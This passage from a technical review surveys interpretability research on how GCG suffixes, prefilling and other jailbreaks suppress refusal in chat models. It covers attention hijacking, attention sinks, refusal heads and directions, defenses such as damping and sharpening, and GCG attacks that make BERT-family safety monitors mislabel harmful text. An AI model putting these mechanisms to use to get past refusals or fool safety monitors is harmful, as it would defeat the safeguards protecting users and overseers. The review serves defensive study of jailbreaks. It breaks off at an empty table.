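On the same requests, prefilling became at least twelve times less successful, while GCG lost only half of its success. If GCG worked purely by getting the model to start agreeing, a model trained to recover from such starts should resist both attacks about equally. Some of the difference may arise because GCG's search can adapt to the model it is attacking, unlike a fixed opening. Still, GCG became less successful, so shallow alignment is evidently part of what a suffix exploits.

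Other training methods also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly they suppress each token of an unsafe response. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training, and the models resisted prefilling better. An optimized suffix that still succeeded against such a model would have to do more than secure a compliant opening, and running Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout would show whether it still worked through the template tokens.

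### How a prefilled opening keeps its hold

Prefilling is a useful comparison for suffixes because it bypasses the template tokens. A suffix must act on those tokens to affect the start of the reply, whereas a prefill leaves the whole prompt, including the template, unchanged and acts only within the reply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens inside the model during prefilling, mainly in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Forcing the reply to begin with "Sure, here is" reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

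Kwon first trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last prompt token. The prefill comes after that token, so it cannot change the probe's reading there. Kwon then added the probe's direction to the activations in the reply, to test whether a signal of harm where the attack operates would restore refusals. For comparison, Kwon added random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. At layer 12, the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of requests, and the random directions did so on 14% on average. At layer 8, the figures were 33% and 16%. Both differences are statistically reliable, and refusals of harmless requests rose little. But individual random directions restored anywhere from 0% to 60% of refusals, so a substantial part of the effect is unrelated to harm.

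The signal's effect depended on where it was added. Adding it over the prefill and roughly the next seven tokens restored about as many refusals (42%) as adding it over the whole reply (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it only to the tokens the model had written, and not to the prefill, restored at most 3%. The outcome therefore depends on an early stretch of the reply rather than on the first word alone, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed more often as the prefill gets longer.

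Kwon also tried two other interventions that passed their controls, and one that did not:

| Change to the attacked run | Refusals restored to | Control | Refusals with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction, layer 12 | 48% | Random directions | 14% |
| Add the harm direction, layer 8 | 33% | Random directions | 16% |
| Add the average difference between refusing and complying runs | 74% | Random direction | 0% |
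| Block early reply tokens from attending to the prefill | 24% | Block an equal amount of attention elsewhere | 1% |
| Replace the whole activation with the harmful average | 97–100% | Replace it with the harmless average | 97–100% |

The effect in the last row looks like the strongest result, but it did not depend on the content of the inserted vector. Inserting an average activation from harmful requests restored nearly every refusal, and so did the control, which used an average from harmless requests. Inserting any activation taken from other requests at that point disrupts the continuation that the prefill had set up, and the model goes back to refusing.

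The prefill might suppress a safety mechanism, or it might simply give the model a text to continue. Kwon ran the same attention knockout on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, which has had no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A model with no trained refusals thus depends on the prefill in much the same way. Most of the prefill's effect appears to come from the ordinary tendency of language models to continue existing text. The safety-trained model differed mainly in moving more probability to refusals once that effect was weakened.

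These experiments cover small models, and the return of refusals didn't carry over cleanly to Qwen2.5-7B. With the prefill, that model refused 24% of requests, and blocking attention to the prefill changed this to 20%. Harmful content did fall to zero, compared with 23% under the control, so the model still depended on the prefill even though refusals didn't increase.

### Whether disruption could explain the suffix results

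Kwon's failed control is a reason for caution about any experiment that counts restored refusal as success. If a safety-trained model refuses whenever something disturbs an attack, many different interventions will restore refusal and so appear to target the attack's mechanism.

The knockout is more vulnerable to this problem than the other experiment on Gemma2-2B, because damage alone could make the attack fail. Testing the other paths out of the suffix helps by showing that not every block harms the attack equally, but those paths may carry very different amounts of attention. To address this, Kwon removed an equal amount of attention from other tokens. For suffixes, that would mean blocking the template tokens from attending to a set of positions outside the suffix that receives the same total attention, which may be hard to find when the suffix takes a large share. Another check would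 be to compare the model's predictions under the knockout with its predictions for the request without the suffix. If the block simply hides the suffix, the two should nearly match.

Patching from a failed attack to a harmful answer is the safer direction to test, because a model that falls back on refusing would count against the result. Damaging the model doesn't easily produce harmful answers either. When Kwon disabled each attention head of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, the model still refused, and when Kwon removed all attention, it wrote gibberish. But those prompts had no suffix, and a suffix that narrowly fails may leave the model so close to complying that even an unrelated disturbance would make it comply. Copying attention outputs from a second suffix that also failed on the same request would test for this. If that copy also produced a harmful answer, the successful suffix's contribution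 would not be what mattered.

The same concern applies to the experiment by Hu and colleagues, which produced refusals by copying activations from a question about bombs into one about cakes. The effect was strong at some tokens and layers and weaker at others, which general damage would not obviously explain, but copying activations from a second harmless question would be a more direct control. The concern applies less to Yu and colleagues' restoration of the refusal signal, which replaced only one component of each activation. Still, Kwon's results with random directions show that even a change that small needs its own control.

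## How suffix tokens crowd the request out of attention

GCG attacks fail when the template tokens cannot attend to the suffix. Either the suffix provides information the attack needs, or it keeps the template tokens from getting enough information from the request. These explanations are hard to separate because each attention head distributes a fixed total of attention, so any attention that goes to the suffix is unavailable for the request.

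### The arithmetic of one head

Consider one attention head at the last template token. From that token's vector the head computes a query, $q$, and from each available token's vector it computes a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. The match between query and key determines how much attention token $j$ gets, and the value is what the head copies from it. Each token gets a score, $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

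$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Every token's score appears in the softmax denominator, so the attention weights always add up to 1. Raising a suffix token's score therefore lowers the weight of every request token, even if the request tokens' own scores stay the same.

Suppose the head can attend only to the request and the suffix, and let $a$ be the suffix's total weight. Then

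$$o = (1-a)\,\bar{v}_{\text{request}} + a\,\bar{v}_{\text{suffix}}$$

where each $\bar{v}$ is the attention-weighted average of the values in that group. If the request has $n_r$ tokens with equal scores, and the suffix has $n_s$ tokens that each score higher by $\Delta$, the request's share is

$$1-a = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n_s}{n_r}\,e^{\Delta}}$$

If the request and the suffix have equal numbers of tokens and equal attention scores, the request gets 50% of the attention. If the suffix tokens score higher by 2, the request's share drops to $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 12%. Length has a much weaker effect than score. With equal scores, the suffix would have to be more than seven times as long as the request to reduce its share that much.

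Experiments with harmless padding also suggest that length alone has little effect. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that reads a harm signal from the last token of the prompt, and tests it on jailbreak prompts with harmless text added at the end. In Llama-8B, adding 50 tokens lowered the detector's F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 1.3 points out of 100, and adding 200 lowered it by only 4.8. GCG suffixes are usually much shorter than 200 tokens, so their effect must come from high attention scores or from the values they supply.

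The same attention pattern can have two quite different results, depending on the suffix's values. Suppose the head would write +4 (in arbitrary units) into the refusal direction if it attended only to the request. The table shows what it writes when a suffix of equal length is added, first with values that are neutral with respect to refusal, then with values that average −1.

| Suffix's advantage in score | Request's share of attention | Written to refusal, neutral suffix | Written to refusal, suffix at −1 |
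|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 100% | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| 0 | 50% | +2.00 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 12% | +0.48 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 2% | +0.07 | −0.91 |

The third column shows dilution, in which the head's contribution to refusal shrinks toward zero but can't become negative. The fourth shows active opposition, in which the contribution becomes negative, so the head reduces the refusal signal. Once the request's share of attention is down to 12%, this requires the suffix's values to average only about −0.54. Under opposition, the suffix can also cancel some of the refusal signal from other components that still detect the harmful request, while dilution leaves that signal intact. The attention weights would be identical in both cases, so the eight heads that Arditi and colleagues saw turn from the request to the suffix in Qwen 1.8B could fit either account.

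In a real prompt, the head can also attend to the template and to the tokens before the request. For a fixed query, adding a suffix still multiplies the weight of every other token by the same factor, $1-a$, where $a$ is the suffix's share of the head's attention. The request therefore loses the same proportion of its weight as the other tokens do. Causal masking prevents the suffix from changing the request's keys, but the query comes from a template token after the suffix. The suffix can alter that token in one layer and so change where it attends in the next. If the request loses more than its proportional share, this suggests that the suffix has changed the query, or that the greater distance between the request and the template tokens has lowered the request's scores.

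### Measuring contributions instead of weights

An attention weight is a poor measure of influence when value vectors differ in size. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value near zero adds almost nothing to the output. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what each token actually supplies. In layer $l$, the contribution of token $j$ to position $i$, summed over the heads, is

$$c^{(l)}_{j \to i} = \sum_h \alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}\, W_O^{(l,h)}\, v^{(l,h)}_j$$

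where $W_O^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix that carries a head's output back into the residual stream. These contributions add up to the layer's whole attention output, $\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_i$. The dominance score of a group of tokens $G$ is the part of that output which the group accounts for:

$$D^{(l)}_{G \to i} = \frac{\Big(\sum_{j \in G} c^{(l)}_{j \to i}\Big) \cdot \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_i}{\big\lVert \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_i \big\rVert^2}$$

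If the groups cover the whole prompt without overlapping, their scores sum to 1, so each score works as a share. However, a group that contributes in the opposite direction to the final output gets a negative score, and the other groups' scores then sum to more than 1. If the refusal direction were the only dimension in the table's third row, the opposing suffix would have a dominance of about 2.2 and the request about −1.2. The neutral suffix would have a dominance of 0, despite receiving 88% of the attention.

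A high dominance score is evidence that a suffix adds content of its own in addition to drawing attention, but it does not show what that content is. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a suffix that is neutral with respect to refusal may still supply most of the output by writing in other directions.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six types of suffix, including GCG's, on 30 harmful requests in Gemma2-2B. At the template tokens, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other types, while the request's share faded from the early layers on, a pattern the researchers call attention hijacking. The comparison with other suffixes is needed because any text directly before the template tokens might supply much of their attention output just by being close. Position alone can't explain GCG's excess over the other types. Suffixes with stronger hijacking also tend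 to work on more requests.

Thirty requests in one model of about 2 billion parameters are limited evidence, but a study of larger models found a similar shift by looking at the attention the request loses.

### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, followed the request's share of attention through the course of a GCG attack. They added up the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the request as the model prepares its first word, and divided by the same sum for the request on its own:

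$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{request}} \alpha_j \text{ with the attack}}{\sum_{j \in \text{request}} \alpha_j \text{ without it}}$$

They computed this for every head in every layer, on 100 harmful requests in Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search, when the suffix was still a placeholder, to about 0.3 at the end. It also dropped significantly in the other three models.

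In the one-head model, if the query stays the same, the attention rate is exactly $1-a$, however much attention the other tokens receive. These numbers would then mean that the placeholder takes about 20% of the attention of a typical head in Gemma2-9B, and the finished suffix about 70%. The search doesn't change the number of tokens, so the further loss must come from which tokens the suffix contains. This is only an approximation, because queries do change from layer to layer.

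Hu, Chen and Ho argue that slipping, the loss of attention to the harmful request, is common to jailbreaks in general. Because other attacks don't build up a prompt token by token, they took finished jailbreak prompts, replaced between 0% and 100% of the attacker's text with the letter "x", and measured attention and success. They tested GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. When they left more of the attacker's text in place, attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a similar decline in models that reason at length before answering, where attention to the harmful request falls as the reasoning gets longer.

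Calling the effect "universal" overstates these results. A row of x's gives a model very little to attend to, so replacing it with almost any real sentence might draw attention away from the request. A better control would replace the attacker's text with harmless prose of the same length. Because jailbreak success and attention to the request change together as the attacker's text is restored, the experiment also can't show whether lost attention causes the jailbreak or merely accompanies it.

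Hijacking and slipping largely describe the same event, but the studies differ in what they can detect. The attention rate counts every head equally and leaves out the values, so it would detect a suffix that takes attention but contributes nothing to the output. The dominance score, which detects suffixes that supply most of the output, would miss it. GCG suffixes stand out on both measures, though the evidence comes from different models.

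### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

Language models already have tokens, called attention sinks, that draw a lot of attention for no obvious reason. The first token of a text, for example, usually receives a large share of attention from most later tokens, even when it is a meaningless marker.

Attention sinks arise at least partly because the softmax makes a head distribute all of its attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. A sink absorbs the excess. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, and no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. With softmax attention, they found sinks across all kinds of input, including random strings of tokens. The sinks form during pretraining, before any training for chat or safety.

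Their measurements also explain how a token can attract so much attention and have little effect. In the Llama3-8B base model, the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key still gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, but its value vector is so short that a head attending to it copies very little. If suffix tokens became sinks of this kind, they would jailbreak a model only by diluting its attention to the request, and they would have low dominance scores. GCG suffixes have high dominance scores, at least in Gemma2-2B, so inert sinks can't be the full explanation there.

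But sinks may not be inert either. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that, across layers, ordinary tokens' value vectors tend to point in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.2), while the first token's values point slightly against them (about −0.2). Setting the first token's values to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-8B made the model worse at predicting text. A short vector that points against the others can have a noticeable effect when it gets most of a head's attention, just as a suffix at −1 outweighs a request at +4 in the table above.

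These results concern the first token, while a suffix sits near the end of the prompt. Other tokens can become sinks too. Earlier work had found some that behave much like the first token, in that they emerge at the same layer, persist through the rest of the network and draw much attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further class that behaves differently. Sinks could therefore plausibly form in the middle or at the end of a prompt, and a search that tries enough strings could find tokens that form them.

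*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tended to become attention sinks across several models and suffix attacks, and that changing the sinks' influence changed the attack's success rate. Amplifying the sinks raised the rate by up to 276%, and weakening them cut it by up to 84%. If these are relative changes, the attack with the 276% increase must have started with a success rate below about 27%, since the rate can't exceed 100%. An 84% reduction would take a rate of 60% to just under 10%. Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect will have been smaller.

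The same study traces the effect to small changes that the sink tokens make along the refusal direction in layer after layer. Together, these changes suppress the refusal signal in the residual stream. This is closer to actively opposing refusal than to diluting the request, since a sink that only took attention away would write nothing along that direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that the refusal direction is important, because the suffix property that best predicted transfer was how far the suffix pushed activations away from it.

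The sink account and the hijacking account are compatible only if the suffix's sink tokens have non-negligible value vectors. These tokens would then attract heavy attention, as the first token does, but contribute more content than it does. Measuring the dominance of each sink token would settle whether they do, and might show that some suffix tokens absorb attention while others supply content.

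### Damping and sharpening

If hijacking causes the jailbreak, weakening it should bring back refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by scaling down the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens, leaving everything else unchanged. The method doesn't require knowing where the suffix starts, or whether there is one, but it relies on GCG suffixes producing these strongest contributions.

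Success on a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama3.1, while scores on standard benchmarks dropped by about 2 points at most. All three models start at 60% because Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a mix of 60% successful and 40% failed prompts. The starting rate therefore doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are, and only the size of the drop is meaningful.

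This intervention is more delicate than the knockout, and a tiny fraction of the contributions evidently accounts for most of the attack's success. The benchmark scores rule out serious damage to the models' abilities, but they don't rule out that the attack failed simply because it was disturbed. Kwon found that a safety-trained model can fall back on refusing when almost anything disturbs an attack. Damping contributions of ordinary size by the same total amount would test for that. It would also help to know how the damping affects harmful requests with no suffix, since the strongest contributions then come from the request and some of them may produce the refusal.

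Hu, Chen and Ho tried a different change, which they call attention sharpening. It divides the scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens without changing the prompt's total attention. They intended sharpening to counteract slipping, but it can do the opposite. In the example where every suffix token scores 2 higher than the request, a temperature of 0.4 widens the gap to 5 and cuts the request's share from 12% to 0.7%. Sharpening helps the request only if some of its tokens outscore the suffix. Suppose the request has ten tokens, nine with a score of 0 and one with a score of 3, and the suffix has ten with a score of 2. The same temperature then raises the request's share from 28% to 55%.

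Hu, Chen and Ho accept that sharpening could gather attention on either the request or the attacker's text. They reason that if it gathers on the request, the model notices the harm and refuses. If it gathers on the attacker's text, the model may lose track of what the user wanted and fail to give a useful answer. Both outcomes count as a failed attack, so a lower success rate does not confirm that sharpening restored attention to the request. On a set of previously successful prompts from GCG and three other attacks, sharpening reduced the success rate to 28% in Gemma2-9B, 47% in Llama3.1-8B, 53% in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B. The models' average win rate against an older reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. An existing defense that weakens the most influential tokens of the prompt did about as well on both measures.

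The damping experiment used suffixes made for the original models, and Ben-Tov and colleagues report none optimized against the change. A new search might get around it. Damping always acts on the top 1%, so a suffix that spread its influence over many moderate contributions would lose much less than one that relies on a few extreme ones. Hu, Chen and Ho, by contrast, repeated the search with sharpening switched on. The table shows their results at $T = 0.2$ beside those for damping.

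| Change | Model | Success without it | Success with it | Suffixes optimized against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | Gemma2 | 60% | 9% | No |
| Damping | Qwen2.5 | 60% | 16% | No |
| Damping | Llama3.1 | 60% | 24% | No |
| Sharpening | Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 11% | Yes |
| Sharpening | Llama3.1-8B | 11% | 9% | Yes |
| Sharpening | Average of four models | 42% | 23% | Yes |

The rows for damping and sharpening come from different prompts and judges, so their effect sizes are not comparable. The new search recovered about half of GCG's original success on average, and nearly all of it on Llama3.1-8B, where GCG had rarely succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B became much harder to attack, possibly because its jailbreaks depended on diffuse attention or because sharpening makes the search itself harder. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

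A third defense, described in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), acts on the refusal signal instead of the attention pattern. It uses a detector to spot attacks, then strengthens the refusal direction at the attention layers. On 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, each with its own optimized suffix, this reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 18%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at 11%. When the suffix was adapted to the defense, it succeeded only by getting past the detector, not by overcoming the stronger signal. Like Yu and colleagues' restoration of the signal, this defense could stop an attack whatever the suffix did to attention, but it does show that a defender can undo the suffix's effect at the attention layers.

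### What attention cannot explain alone

Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions a suffix's contributions take and what the MLP layers do with them. The first question is easier to investigate. The sink study suggests that the contributions oppose the refusal signal, but a direct test would remove the refusal direction from them while keeping the attention weights fixed. Each suffix token would still take its share of attention but add nothing for or against refusal. If the attack still worked, dilution would be enough to explain it, whereas a refusal would mean that the suffix had been pushing against the signal.

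The role of the MLPs is harder to separate from that of attention, because MLPs both shape attention's input and process its output. A head computes its keys and values from the residual stream, which already contains the output of earlier MLP layers. Gu and colleagues cite work on Llama-2 in which early MLP layers greatly enlarge the first token's vector, which leads to the sink in later layers. Wong and colleagues found something similar for sinks at later tokens. In early layers, they replaced the residual stream vectors, attention outputs or MLP outputs of tokens about to become sinks with the average for ordinary tokens. This often prevented the sink from forming, and it worked more reliably the later they made the replacement. An attention sink can therefore begin with an MLP's response to a particular token. MLPs also process whatever the template tokens have collected, and because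 MLPs are nonlinear, a small change in their input can produce a large change in what they add to the refusal signal.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a jailbreak's effect lies outside attention. It scores each layer for signs of a jailbreak and then skips the most suspicious parts of the network. When it skipped only attention components, 39 of 100 jailbreak prompts still worked, compared with 22 when it skipped the full output of the selected layers. The two methods left 92 and 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected, respectively. Skipping a layer's full output also removes its attention, so the difference of 17 prompts doesn't cleanly measure the MLPs' contribution, and the test covered jailbreaks in general rather than suffixes alone. Still, such a gap would be surprising if jailbreaks worked through attention alone.

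Strings placed before the request are the clearest exception to the crowding account, since most attention stays on the request even when they work. Eddoubi and colleagues found that such strings succeeded 35% of the time on Llama-2-7B, slightly less often than suffixes, and 60% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, clearly more often than suffixes. The adversarial string received more attention only in the earlier layers. Causal masking may explain this, because a string that comes first can alter the request's vectors. By the time the template tokens attend to the request, the information they receive may no longer lead to a refusal. A suffix cannot alter those vectors, so it can only compete with the request for attention at the template tokens.

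## Which attention heads and neurons carry the effect

Measurements of whole layers can't show which parts of a layer an attack depends on. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads and an MLP with thousands of neurons. The MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by its neuron's activation. Three studies from 2026 trace jailbreaks to particular heads or neurons, but the ones they identify are at very different depths in the model.

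### Shared neurons in safety classifiers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) examines GCG attacks on four safety classifiers from the BERT family, which are compact models that read text but don't write replies. The classifiers label text as safe or unsafe, and an attack succeeds when a classifier labels harmful text as safe.

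The study combines activation patching with attribution patching, a faster approximation. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component tested. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate how the classifier's score $L$ would change if an activation $a$ took the value $a'$ from another run:

$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a L$$

One gradient calculation gives estimates for every neuron at every position.

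In all four classifiers, early MLP neurons at the suffix positions first produced a misleading signal. Attention then carried this signal to other positions. This step depended on the suffix tokens' keys, so the suffix also drew the attention that spread the signal.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that some suffix tokens become attention sinks in chat models. These tokens likely correspond to the second stage.

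Independent GCG runs converged on the same small set of MLP neurons. Readable adversarial examples written from interpretations of these neurons also worked against NemoGuard, a family of Nvidia safety monitors about ten times larger than the original monitors. This is good evidence for the interpretations, because wrong ones would be unlikely to produce examples that work on another model. It doesn't show that NemoGuard has matching neurons, since both kinds of monitor may have learned the same misleading correlations from their training data.

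Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that safety monitors often rely on keywords that happen to correlate with a label, and that the monitors become less accurate when the keywords' distribution changes. If harmless training examples often mentioned homework, for instance, a monitor might learn to treat the word as a sign of safety.

The gibberish strings themselves may be more specific to one model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested 20-token GCG suffixes aimed at DeBERTa, a BERT-family classifier, on 49 prompts. DeBERTa's score diverged enough from the score of Llama Guard, a monitor built on a language model, to raise an alarm on 37 prompts, compared with 6 for random suffixes of the same length. Pairs of monitors that did not include DeBERTa showed no significant effect. Several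 monitors may therefore share a weakness even if a particular string exploits it in only one of them.

### What may not carry over to chat models

BERT models are bidirectional, so every position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A suffix can therefore change the vectors of the harmful request that precedes it. Causal masking prevents this in a chat model.

The attacks also have different goals. An attack on a classifier searches for anything that makes a text look safe, so the shared neurons may detect signs of harmless text and have no role in starting a reply. A classifier also makes only one decision, whereas a chat model has to keep answering. The suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied still affected the reply after it had opened by agreeing.

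Some evidence suggests that suffixes converge in chat models too. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the features that different strings activated most strongly, using Jaccard similarity (the number of features two strings share, divided by the number that appear in either). Adversarial suffixes were three to five times more similar to each other than to random strings. However, these features are directions in the residual stream, not individual neurons, and the overlap may partly reflect surface traits such as fragments of code. Comparing them with GCG strings that failed would help separate such traits from whatever makes an attack work.

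### Early heads that attacks suppress

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for heads in chat models that feed the refusal direction. They took the direction $r$ from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B and traced it backward:

$$r_v^{(l,h)} = \big(W_O^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} r^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h \big(W_V^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} r_v^{(l,h)}$$

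Here $W_V$ is a head's value matrix and $W_O$ is its output matrix. The first equation gives the direction head $h$ of layer $l$ would have to write in to raise the refusal signal. The second gives the direction to look for one layer earlier. A head's score is the extent of its output along $r_v$ at the last template token.

Yin and colleagues compared each head's scores on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks of those same harmful requests. They kept heads whose score distributions for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half. They counted a head as changed by the attack if its distributions for refused and jailbroken requests also overlapped by less than half. They called heads whose average score fell "adversarially compromised" and those whose score rose "safety-aligned".

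| Model | Heads analyzed | Distinguish harm, little changed by attack | Compromised | Safety-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the compromised heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The 70B model showed a similar order. But the exact counts depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama-3-8B, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves 7 compromised heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45.

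Yin and colleagues tested whether the compromised heads matter by subtracting $0.8\,r_v$ from their outputs at the last template token of plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Changing all of them raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for equal numbers of random heads. In the 70B model, changing eight heads made almost no difference, but changing 40 raised the rate from 6% to 97% on a set of 50 requests.

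If a model's safety depends on only a few attention heads, spreading it across more heads should make the model harder to attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) does this by dropping out attention heads during training, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks.

The intervention shows that a few early heads can control refusal, but it pushes their outputs against refusal by a fixed amount instead of just silencing them, which may exceed what a real attack does. Setting each head to its value during a successful attack would be a fairer test. The randomly chosen control heads are also an imperfect comparison, because they will often lie deeper, and a change in the first layers affects every layer after it. Random heads from the same early layers would show whether position alone accounts for some of the effect.

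In one published reply, the altered Llama-3-8B was asked how to evade a laboratory's screening tools and gave a guide to using them. This suggests that the early changes can disturb how the model interprets a request. Yin and colleagues argue that the replies generally stayed coherent and on topic, but they did not run standard ability tests.

They also suppressed the safety-aligned heads during successful attacks. This lowered average activation strength across the middle-layer heads by 18% in Llama-2-7B and 14% in Llama-3-8B, so the safety-aligned heads supply some of the signal that survives an attack. The attacks had already reduced that strength by about 44% and 28%, compared with plain harmful requests, so the middle layers stay only partly active.

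When each head's score is divided among the tokens it attends to, the two groups differ mainly in the contribution from the attacker's text. The request's own tokens contributed about equally to both. The attacker's text lowered the compromised heads' scores by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations relative to harmless requests and raised the safety-aligned heads' scores by about the same amount. Dilution alone would not push a score below the harmless average, so the attacker's text appears to actively lower the compromised heads' scores rather than just dilute them.

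It is unclear how far these findings apply to optimized suffixes. The attacks included GCG, but Yin and colleagues pooled its results with those of AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking and did not report them separately. Of about 10,000 attempts, only 378 on Llama-2-7B, 176 on Llama-3-8B and 40 on Llama-3-70B turned a refusal into an answer, and GCG may account for a small share of those. The intervention also used no attack text.

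### Heads that write refusal or agreement

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope* (2026), started from the words of the reply and did report GCG separately. They trained probes on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then found the vocabulary tokens that best matched each end of the resulting direction. For Llama-2-7B, these were "Sorry" and "Sure". Every head and MLP layer $c$ then received a refusal score:

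$$\mathrm{rs}_c = F_c(x)\cdot\big(u_{\text{Sorry}} - u_{\text{Sure}}\big)$$

where $F_c(x)$ is the component's output and each $u$ is the vector the model uses to compute that token's score as the next word. A positive result favors refusal. He and colleagues ranked the components and kept those above the largest gap in the ranking.

In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. Among the MLPs, the one in layer 22 contributed most to agreement. Vicuna-7B's refusal and agreement heads are in the same places, and the 13B versions of the two models share a different pair. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat both come from the Llama-2 base model, so these heads probably acquired their roles before either model's chat training.

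"Agreement head" is a loose label, because on harmless requests the layer-26 head promotes words such as "Introduction" and "abstract", which could open any informative text. The table gives the results for GCG, scaled so that the refusal head has a value of 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head has a value of 1 on harmless ones.

| Model | Agreement head, plain harmful request | Agreement head, with GCG | Refusal head, harmless request | Refusal head, with GCG |
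|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna-13B | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

GCG strongly activated the agreement head in every model, while the refusal head kept 73% to 100% of its usual activity. GCG did not suppress refusal components in Llama-2-7B, although He and colleagues conclude that all jailbreaks suppress them and strengthen agreement components. When they decoded a GCG prompt layer by layer in this model, both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the five most likely next words, and agreement was well ahead only in the last few layers.

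Other attacks gave different results in Llama-2-7B. DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, reduced the refusal head to 0.10 and raised the agreement head to 1.00. GPTFuzz, which mutates jailbreak templates, reduced the refusal head to 0.28 but left the agreement head at 0.07. AutoDAN left the refusal head at 0.76 and the agreement head at 0.02.

GCG's high agreement scores come partly from the attack's design, since its search rewards responses that open by agreeing. The refusal scores are harder to interpret because the averages may include failed attempts, and GCG succeeded on only 24% of requests to Llama-2-7B. He et al. measured what the heads contribute without switching them off, so their results don't show that an attack needs either head.

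He and colleagues also tracked the heads through the reply, using one example prompt for each attack. On a plain harmful request, the refusal head was most active during the reply's opening words. In the AutoDAN example, the model began by apologizing while the refusal head was active, then the head's activity faded and the model answered. In the DeepInception example, the heads' activity resembled that for a harmless request throughout. The paper also plots a GCG example but discusses only the other two attacks. Even in the AutoDAN example, the timing doesn't establish that the fading activity caused the model to answer, because the words already written also affect what the head does next.

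### Why the components differ

Yin and colleagues and He and colleagues both studied Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but they identified entirely different heads in Llama-2-7B. Their methods made overlap very unlikely. Yin and colleagues stopped at layer 14 in that model, so they could not have found heads in layers 21 and 26. He and colleagues counted only direct contributions to the next word, which tends to favor late layers and misses heads that act by changing the input to later layers.

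| Models | Components found | Depth | Effects the method can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
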